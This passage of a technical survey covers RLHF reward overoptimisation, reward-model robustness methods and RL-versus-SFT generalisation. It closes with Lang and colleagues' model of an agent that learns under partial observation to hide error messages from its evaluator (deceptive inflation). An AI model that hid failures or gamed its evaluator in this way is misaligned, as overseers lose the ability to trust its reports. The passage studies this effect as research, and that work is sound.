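where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and takes about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence to return to zero.

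Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and they acknowledge that it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same across reward model sizes while b shrank smoothly as size increased, so a larger reward model mostly delayed and softened the decline. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but training for one pass over four times as many did.

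Policy size made less difference than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between learned and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method may be too strict or too loose for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against learned scores rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

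### Why noise alone does not cause a decline

Random error in the scores is enough to make the learned reward overstate the gain. If the target reward is normally distributed and the error is independent, normally distributed and zero on average, then among responses with learned reward s,

E[r⋆] = μ + (s − μ) · Var(r⋆) / (Var(r⋆) + Var(error))

where μ is the average target reward. If the error has a third of the target reward's variance, three-quarters of any rise in the learned reward is real. The fraction is always positive, so selecting for higher scores never lowers the target reward.

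Since the gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues infer that something else was going wrong. They mainly blame reward shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it would learn to score longer answers higher. The policy would then write answers longer than any in that data, even where the extra words no longer help. They attribute b in the fitted formulas mostly to this problem, and the shortfall in a to ordinary noise. This interpretation is reasonable, but the curves would look the same if b had another cause.

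The gold model also limits what the experiment can show. It had the same GPT-3 architecture as the models learning from it, so they may have shared weaknesses that people don't have. The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement.

### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of target rewards with standard deviation σ, and suppose that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average target reward by more than

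σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so the policy can at best pick the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

If 2pM is 600, the limit is 3.6σ and K stops mattering above 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.2σ and the threshold for K to 8.7, so more data justifies only a little more optimisation.

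Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each amount of data M, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached, with N up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. This is convincing evidence of strongly diminishing returns, but it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M, which fitted slightly better for the same reward model when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so the variety of the data grew along with its quantity.

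Their theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, they use an ideal reward model that scores each response by its expected target reward given the comparisons. With these scores, every policy's average learned reward equals its average target reward, so further optimisation is at worst useless. Target reward can decline only if the reward model is more confident about unfamiliar responses than its data justifies.

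DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which covers DPO and related methods.

### When a low average error is not enough

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that a reward model with a low training error can still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. Suppose the learned and target rewards are both 0.5 for every response except one. The reference model produces that response about once in 22,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 1, although its target reward is 0. The average absolute error is only about 0.00005. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy for the learned reward gives the bad response half the time, and the average target reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

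Here a higher β would help, because rewards between 0 and 1 limit how much any response can gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that without such a limit, a KL penalty may offer no protection at all. Everything depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, so that for every c > 0

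exp(c · t) · P(r > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

If the reference model's learned rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose that P(r > t) = 1/t². A policy that picks a response scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves normally, raises the average learned reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. A policy that picks a response scoring above a million once in 100,000 cases also raises the average by at least about 10, but its KL divergence is only 0.00015. The other 99,999 responses are unchanged, so the average target reward hardly changes. With an exponential tail, P(r > t) = exp(−t), a gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

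Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the target reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the target reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average target reward grows without limit as β falls.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring text found a response that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. But this response was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

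Heavy tails are therefore a gap in the theory, but they probably don't cause overoptimisation in practice. They are strictly impossible when responses have a maximum length, and developers can rule out their effects by bounding the reward. Kwa and colleagues also note that training might not find the harmful policies they prove exist. The independence assumption looks like a bigger weakness in the theory than heavy tails. A reward model's errors depend on the response, and a policy that writes ever longer answers will keep meeting the same error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

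### Collecting new comparisons

If reward shift causes the decline, collecting new human comparisons of the latest policy's responses before each round of training should postpone or prevent it.

Gao and colleagues calculated what this might be worth. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k, each starts a fresh curve with the same a and b, and the distances add up. The total gain is then

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k

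so k rounds add b · d · log k to the gain from a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds give about 2.4 times the gain. The improvement comes entirely from b, the part that they attribute to reward shift, and new rounds do nothing about ordinary noise.

This is only a prediction, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became very short. It is also far from clear that a and b would stay constant, because later rounds start from a better policy, whose responses may be harder for labellers to tell apart. The formula also ignores the cost of the labels, which is the main reason developers look for alternatives.

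### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct the reward model without new labels. They argue that standard RLHF can fail to find the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. For example, answers might improve with length up to 200 words and then get worse, while the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the SFT model's answers are mostly shorter than 200 words, the best line slopes upwards, and more comparisons of such answers won't change that. Once the policy's answers are mostly longer than 200 words, the best line for them slopes downwards.

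The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent the target reward. If it could, the same reward model would be best for both sets of answers, and with unlimited data the conflict would disappear.

The correction gives each old comparison a weight equal to how much more often the current policy would produce that pair:

weight = [π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)] / [π_SFT(y_w | x) · π_SFT(y_l | x)]

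In the three-response example at β = 0.1, a comparison between B and C would count 118 times as much as usual. The reward model then fits best on the responses the policy now produces. But the weighting adds no new information, and a few comparisons come to dominate the training, so the bound on the reward model's estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model this way between stretches of PPO, each time resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the latest policy. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred each method's responses to the dataset's reference responses. The second method samples new responses from the current policy and retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for them.

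| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| New responses, synthetic labels | 57.1% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| Reweighted comparisons, three rounds | 73.6% | 89.6% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

Using synthetic labels did worse than plain PPO in three of the four tests. The policy's current responses seem to be of little use to a reward model unless they are reliably judged. However, Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own implementation of this method, and its results varied a lot between runs.

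Ackermann and colleagues' own method produces large gains for summaries, which held up when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model, with a rise from 57.0% to 70.4%. But these gains are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. The raw weights vary so much for long texts that they raise them to the power 0.001. A pair that is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable under the new policy then counts at most about 1.1 times as much as before, so the retrained reward model has almost the same objective as the original.

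An ablation on summaries also supports this. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new KL reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from letting the policy move further in stages while keeping the old reward model. Lowering β alone did not match the full method. With less flattening (powers up to 0.03), the win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend. Each of these checks used a single training run.

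The result is hard to reconcile with a simple reward-shift account. If the original reward model had already become unreliable on the policy's responses, letting the policy move further should have made matters worse. Perhaps the usual penalty stopped these runs well before the peak, and the staged reference let them move further while the reward model was still reliable.

### Making old and new responses look alike

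Another approach changes which features the reward model uses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes a method called DIAL, which uses labelled comparisons from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. A critic network learns to identify a text's domain from the language model's internal representations. The language model learns to produce representations that the critic can't tell apart, while a reward layer learns from the source comparisons. If this keeps the score from depending on features that differ between the domains, the score may depend on features they share.

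Their bound has the form

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other, and K limits how fast the score can change. Unlike the coverage coefficient, W can be small even when the two domains have no responses in common.

When a reward model trained on English judged Korean, Thai and Chinese text, DIAL raised its accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% on average. When one trained on clean text judged noisy text, DIAL raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3%. With only ten labelled safety comparisons, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When a reward model trained on short arguments scored full essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, which is far below the 0.86 of a reward model trained on essay scores.

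These tests support the idea that a reward model can adapt to a new domain without labels there, but they don't test it on a policy's changing responses. One could treat the SFT model's samples as the source and the current policy's samples as the target, but this could teach the reward model to ignore flaws the policy has introduced. Ignoring the difference between languages is harmless because a translated answer is about as good as the original. But if the policy has started to pad its answers, padding is the difference between new responses and old, and a reward model that learned to ignore it would no longer penalise it.

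### Planning for a wrong reward

Robust methods accept that some scores are wrong and choose a policy that does tolerably well anyway. The standard approach considers every reward function within a distance δ of the learned one and maximises the policy's average reward under the worst of them. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward function. If δ limits the total change in the scores for a prompt, the worst-case regret is

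δ + max over y of [r(y) − δ · π(y)] − E[r]

The middle term is largest for a response that scores high but has too little probability, so the method spreads probability over several high-scoring responses.

In the three-response example, a policy that maximised the learned reward would always answer with C, for a target reward of 0.1. With δ = 0.8, the size of the actual error, minimising regret gives C 75% of the time and B 25%, for an average target reward of 0.2. Maximising the worst-case reward gives B and C half the time each, for an average of 0.3. The worst-case method, which is more cautious, does better here because it ignores the learned ranking of B and C, which is wrong, but it would discard useful information if the ranking were right.

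Real rankings may be right often enough for regret to be the better choice. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Standard robust optimisation reached only 0.79, so caution alone does not explain the improvement.

Minimising regret requires no new labels and adds only a small bonus to the reward during training. But it still requires a value for δ, and the comparisons don't show how wrong the reward model is on responses that nobody has compared. Wang and colleagues adjust δ according to how far the policy has drifted, which assumes that error grows with distance. They also report the highest gold reward reached during training. A developer wouldn't have that gold reward, and so would still need new human judgements to decide when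 to stop training.

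## Whether the improvement carries over to new kinds of prompt

The generalisation bound from Li and colleagues covers new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, but users also make requests unlike any training prompt. The prompt factor in the coverage bound limits how misleading the learned scores can be on such requests, but it doesn't predict how good the answers will be.

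The claim that RLHF generalises better than SFT can mean either that RLHF gives better answers to new kinds of prompt or that the quality of its answers falls less when the prompts change. Suppose one method wins 50% of comparisons on familiar prompts and 30% on new ones, while another wins 40% and 20%. The first gives better answers to the new prompts, but both lose 20 percentage points.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

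*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was the main early test of whether the improvement carries over to new kinds of prompt. It compared SFT, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF with PPO, all on the first LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues trained the summarisation models on about 120,000 Reddit posts and 64,000 comparisons, then tested them on news articles as well as Reddit posts. For instruction following, they tested existing models on three sets of prompts: new instructions generated in the same way as the training set, the more varied AlpacaEval, and Sequential Instructions, in which each prompt asks for several connected steps. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer.

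RLHF beat SFT on every test set, whether the prompts were familiar or new. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF at summarisation and worse at following instructions. The methods differed much less clearly in how far their performance fell on new prompts. All three lost about the same amount between Reddit and news, and between the familiar instructions and AlpacaEval. RLHF lost clearly less than SFT only on Sequential Instructions. In direct comparisons, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5% higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions.

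A small check against human judgement makes the news result less certain. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while human labellers preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. With so few articles, each of these figures has a standard error of up to about 9 points, so the check neither supports nor refutes GPT-4's ranking.

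The reward model's agreement with people fell only slightly, from 75.8% on the Reddit comparisons to 71.6% on the news comparisons, where people also agreed less with one another. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16 got worse on news because the SFT model wrote worse candidates, not because the reward model chose badly among them. This fits the idea that judging carries over more easily than writing. However, a policy trained with RLHF doesn't use the reward model when it answers a user, so on news articles it has only what it learned from Reddit posts.

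RLHF also made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, and after RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied one another, hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 didn't have this effect on wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't be the cause. Raising β made the summaries even less varied and generally worse. According to the formula for the optimal policy, a high β should instead bring the policy back towards the more varied SFT model, so these runs may have ended some distance from the optimum.

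### Card games and street directions

The slogan that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used two tasks whose answers a program can check. In a card game, the model must combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through real streets. Each task has a text version and a version with images.

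Chu and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B until it could follow the format, then trained that checkpoint further with either SFT or PPO, using equal computation. They trained on one version of the rules or images, and the table shows scores on another. Scores are the percentage of games solved, except for navigation with new directions, where they are the percentage of correct steps.

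| Task | Change at test time | Starting model | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards count as 11 to 13, not 10 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Face cards count as 11 to 13, not 10 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Left and right, not compass points | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Left and right, not compass points | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
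| Cards, images | Red suits, not black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | Other cities, not New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is the most quoted of these results. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, takes it to mean that SFT destroyed spatial reasoning the model already had. The score doesn't show that, because a model that kept answering "north" when only "left" or "right" counted would score close to zero even if it still knew which way to go.

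PPO's advantage also depended on the set-up. The checker flagged wrong answers, and the model could then try again. PPO raised the score on the new card rule by 5.99 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.48 with a single check. Without the initial SFT, PPO failed completely, because the untuned model's output was rambling and the checker could find no answer to reward. PPO also failed to recover performance on the new rule when started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

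### How much depends on the SFT data

Every prompt in Chu and colleagues' SFT data stated the same rule, so a model could reach the lowest possible loss without reading it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes most of the apparent memorisation to such fixed prompts. On its decision-making tasks, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning once the training prompts varied and the demonstrations included reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also traces the generalisation gap between the two methods to the data, and tries to close it in vision-language models by filtering the SFT examples.

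Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested the claim about SFT more systematically. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, written by another model and checked by a program. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at coding and science, and it was worse at following instructions. Results like this are the usual evidence that SFT doesn't generalise. Ren and colleagues then kept training for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and finished above those of the base model.

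Extra passes over the same problems helped more than extra problems. With the number and size of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on a graduate-level science test, while one pass over all the problems gave 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only with 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased.

The table shows how the kind of data affected the 14-billion-parameter model.

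| Training data | Competition maths | Coding | Science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

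The arithmetic game contains almost no mathematical knowledge, yet training on it improved models' performance in coding and science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach. Weaker base models gained less. Qwen3-8B improved by only 1.9 points on coding, and even smaller models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits. Although the training improved reasoning on new tasks, it also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

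These experiments show that SFT can generalise, but they don't compare it with reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with Qwen2.5-7B in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the model's average score on twelve other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched reinforcement learning at mathematics but scored lower on the other tasks. However, reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it scored nearly as well on the other tasks. When the training data also included about 98,000 incorrect attempts, SFT matched reinforcement learning on those tasks.

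SFT did best, and beat reinforcement learning, when 90% of its data came from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model. This is good evidence that the training text matters more than the choice of loss. It provides little evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because a developer would need to run reinforcement learning first to get most of that data.

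At least one recent result favours reinforcement learning over SFT. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained a Llama model on one task that involved predicting its own behaviour, then tested it on several others. Reinforcement learning alone did best, SFT followed by reinforcement learning came second, and SFT alone did worst. The suggested reason is that SFT locked the model into one answer format.

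Chu and colleagues' results still stand for SFT on narrow data with identical instructions. This kind of training can badly damage performance on a changed task, while reinforcement learning from a reasonable starting point usually does not. The general claim that SFT only memorises does not hold. How well SFT generalises depends heavily on the data, the length of training and the base model, and in many comparisons all three were unfavourable to SFT.

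### Keeping old abilities and gaining new ones

Reinforcement learning can score higher than SFT on a new task because it improved the model or because SFT made the model worse. In Chu and colleagues' text navigation test, PPO finished 90.5 points ahead of SFT, with 11 points coming from PPO's improvement and 79.5 from SFT's decline. In their test in new cities, most of the gap came from PPO's improvement, which accounted for 61.1 of the 66.7 points.

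In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with both methods on the same mathematics data and tested them on five sets of general questions. Averaging the models' scores separates the two effects.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7 | 40.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0 | 32.6 | 47.8 |

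For the larger model, nearly all of the advantage came from keeping what the base model could already do. The smaller model seems to have gained a real general ability, but about 60% of its gain came from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, where its score rose from 20.1% to 50.5%. That test has five options per question, so the base model did no better than guessing. It may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the required form.

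The same problem affects Hou and colleagues' averages. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, their base model scored 9.2%, one SFT model 1.1%, and the reinforcement-learning model 45.7%. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1%, so the SFT model was probably not giving answers that the scoring program could read. Some of what these studies call general reasoning may therefore be the ability to finish an answer properly, which is useful but much less impressive.

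### Staying close to the starting model

Why would reinforcement learning keep more of what a model already knows? Suppose a question has two correct answers. The starting model π₀ gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time. Many policies would score 100%, but they differ in how far they are from π₀:

| Policy | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|
| Always B | 2.30 |
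| Always A | 0.51 |
| A and B in their original 6:1 ratio | 0.36 |

If the demonstrations contain only B, SFT pulls the model towards the correct answer furthest from what it already tends to say. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for any correct answer does not favour B over the other correct answers. It samples answers the model already tends to give and makes the correct ones more likely.

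Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that under idealised conditions this process ends at the closest policy that is always right. When any mixture of answers is possible, that policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) / π₀(correct | x) for correct answers, and 0 for the rest

Its distance from the starting model is −log π₀(correct | x), or −log 0.7 = 0.36 in the example. The formula for the optimal RLHF policy gives the same result when the reward is 0 or 1 and β approaches zero.

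To test whether closeness matters, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They ran dozens of settings for each method, without a KL penalty, and measured performance on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

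The amount of forgetting closely followed KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on prompts from the new task. For the language models, a curve based on this number alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The 96% that Lambert quotes comes from a toy experiment, in which a small network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and was tested on whether it could still recognise clothes. In that experiment, the size of the weight change explained at most 58% of the variation.

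The theorem and the measurement use opposite directions of the KL divergence. A policy that never gives the wrong answer has an infinite KL(π₀ ‖ π), because the starting model gives that answer 30% of the time. The theorem therefore explains the measured pattern only loosely, although in the toy experiment the KL divergence in the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93).

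Other experiments support the explanation more directly. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that differed in whether they sampled from the current policy and whether they learned from wrong answers. The two that sampled from the current policy caused less forgetting, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. In the digit task, they could calculate the correct labels closest to the starting model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so SFT causes forgetting only when its data moves the model far from where it started.

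However, a single batch of the model's own text may not be enough to prevent forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT on responses from the initial policy still caused severe forgetting, while generating new responses at the start of each pass reduced it. The forgetting is a little surprising, because correct responses sampled from the starting model follow exactly the closest distribution in the theorem. Perhaps the model overfitted to a limited sample.

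On-policy training has much less room to help in distillation, because the student has to match one particular teacher, whichever model writes the text, and can't choose between near and distant solutions. This would explain why the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the source of the text in Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments, which otherwise seem to contradict the earlier findings.

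Staying close also has a cost, because on-policy training seldom adds new strategies. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, instead keep fixed demonstrations but give more weight to tokens that become more predictable when the model sees the task, which they measure by

log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

They report better results than ordinary SFT on mathematics and code, particularly on harder tests. Their mathematics data came from NuminaMath, though, and Ren and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on NuminaMath solutions did harm, so the baseline may have been weak. The method doesn't escape the trade-off either. If p is the token's current probability and c a version of the measure above scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final weight is

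p · (exp(c/λ) − 1) / (1 + p · (exp(c/λ) − 1))

where λ controls how far each update can go. With c/λ = 3, a token with a probability of 50% has a weight of 0.91, but one with a probability of 0.1% has a weight of 0.02. The tokens that would be newest to the model still count for very little.

### Changes inside the model

Shi, Han and colleagues looked for the same difference in the models' internal activity. They trained a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of two or more models as combinations of shared features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they compared how much it contributed to reconstructing the activations of the base model and of the fine-tuned one:

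share = ‖W_tuned‖ / (‖W_base‖ + ‖W_tuned‖)

Each W is the set of weights that turns the feature back into one model's activations. A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means only the fine-tuned model uses it.

Most features stayed near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then changed little. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training and left most of the base model's features intact. These results agree with the evidence on KL divergence, but they don't by themselves explain why the model improves on other tasks.

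Shi, Han and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. For each task, they found the features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model, then kept only those that appeared on every task. Disabling this small set of features in the reinforcement-learning model made it significantly worse across tasks. Amplifying them in the base model improved it, including on tasks not used to select the features.

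The second intervention is more convincing, because disabling almost any useful feature could make a model worse. It suggests that reinforcement learning partly strengthens abilities the base model already has. It is less clear what the features do. If some of the base model's failures were badly formatted answers, some of these features may control how the model presents an answer rather than how it reasons.

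### From checked answers to learned rewards

Of these comparisons, only Kirk and colleagues' used a reward model trained on preferences. The other reinforcement-learning experiments mainly based rewards on answers or outcomes that a program could check, so their conclusions apply only partly to RLHF.

The benefit of sampling from the current policy should carry over, since it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. The warnings about unfair SFT baselines should carry over too. Kirk and colleagues trained their summarisation models with SFT for only one pass over the data, as in the short runs that misled earlier researchers about reasoning. Reddit summaries are far easier to fit than long mathematical solutions, though, so more passes might have changed little. As with InstructGPT, RLHF also benefited from human comparisons that SFT didn't use.

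The argument about the closest solution does not apply as easily to a learned reward. It relies on all correct answers earning the same reward, so that training can stop at the mixture of them nearest the reference model. A learned reward almost never scores two answers exactly equally. In the three-response example without a penalty, the policy ends up always answering C, at a KL divergence of 4.6 from the reference model. With a checker that accepted both B and C, it could stop at a divergence of 2.3.

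RLHF therefore relies partly on an explicit KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, whereas training on checked rewards can do this without one. According to Lambert, checked rewards are also much less prone to overoptimisation, and developers of reasoning models have often dropped the penalty. The recipes for GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models leave it out.

Even with the penalty, RLHF can cause forgetting. InstructGPT's performance on public language benchmarks fell during RLHF, so OpenAI added training on pretraining text to restore it. This is direct evidence that being on-policy is not enough to ensure that RLHF preserves old abilities.

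It is also uncertain whether RLHF produces new general abilities like those seen in reasoning models. Checking a calculation helps in both physics and algebra, and a program can reliably encourage it by rewarding correct answers. But a preference for short Reddit summaries that mention the main problem may not help much with a legal contract. If the reward model also gave confident wording too high a score, the policy could use such wording when it writes about the contract, along with anything useful it had learned.

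## What the learned reward leaves out of alignment

If RLHF teaches a policy to use confident wording, either the reward model overrated such wording or the labellers did. Only the first case is an error under the theory, because if labellers overrate confident answers, the target reward r⋆ does too, and so would a perfect reward model.

Let g(x, y) be how good a response really is for the person who receives it. The learned reward then overstates the policy's quality by

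E[r − g] = E[r − r⋆] + E[r⋆ − g]

with averages over the policy's own responses. The reward-shift bound limits only the first term. New comparisons can reduce that term but not the second, which RLHF may increase because it favours whatever people overrate. The theorems also assume that one target reward can stand for everyone, and they don't cover how a policy behaves on tasks unlike those in training.

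### Evaluators who see only part of the work

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands while its user sees only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model what RLHF learns from such a user. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its real value, and o(s) the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what might have happened and judges the work by its expected value:

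G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible s′

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install software. It can skip the task, try with error messages visible, or try with error messages hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt succeeds half the time, and that a success is worth 4, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3 and skipping 0. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the task. An empty log therefore seems to be worth 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6.

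| Strategy | Real average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Try with errors visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Try with errors hidden | 0.5 | 1.7 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors unless the evaluator believes that more than two-thirds of empty logs conceal a failure. Once the agent always hides its errors, every empty log does conceal a failure, and an evaluator who knew this would correctly value the strategy at 0.5. The model assumes that the evaluator's belief doesn't adjust to the policy. This assumption is pessimistic about attentive evaluators, but reasonable for labellers who judge isolated samples from a policy that keeps changing.

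Lang and colleagues prove that mistakes of this kind take one of two forms. Let J be a policy's real average value, J_obs its average value to the evaluator, E⁺ the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If the policy RLHF prefers has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J, then its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher, so it has a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. The increase in E⁺ is called deceptive inflation. The decrease in E⁻ is called overjustification, which means accepting a real loss in order to look as good as one is. Co-author Scott Emmons illustrated both in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child who has to clean the house. Deceptive inflation is sweeping dirt under the couch. Overjustification is carrying a broom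 through the living room so that the parents notice, even though there is a shorter route and they are trying to watch television.

An evaluator that is too suspicious can therefore also do harm. In another example, an installation prints no message when it succeeds, and a suspicious evaluator concludes that the agent did nothing. RLHF then trains the agent to print a long log that the user would rather not see.

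"Deceptive" here describes an effect on the evaluator's beliefs, not the agent's intent. Emmons told Filan that the definition leaves out the agent's internal reasoning on purpose, because trial and error is enough to produce the behaviour.

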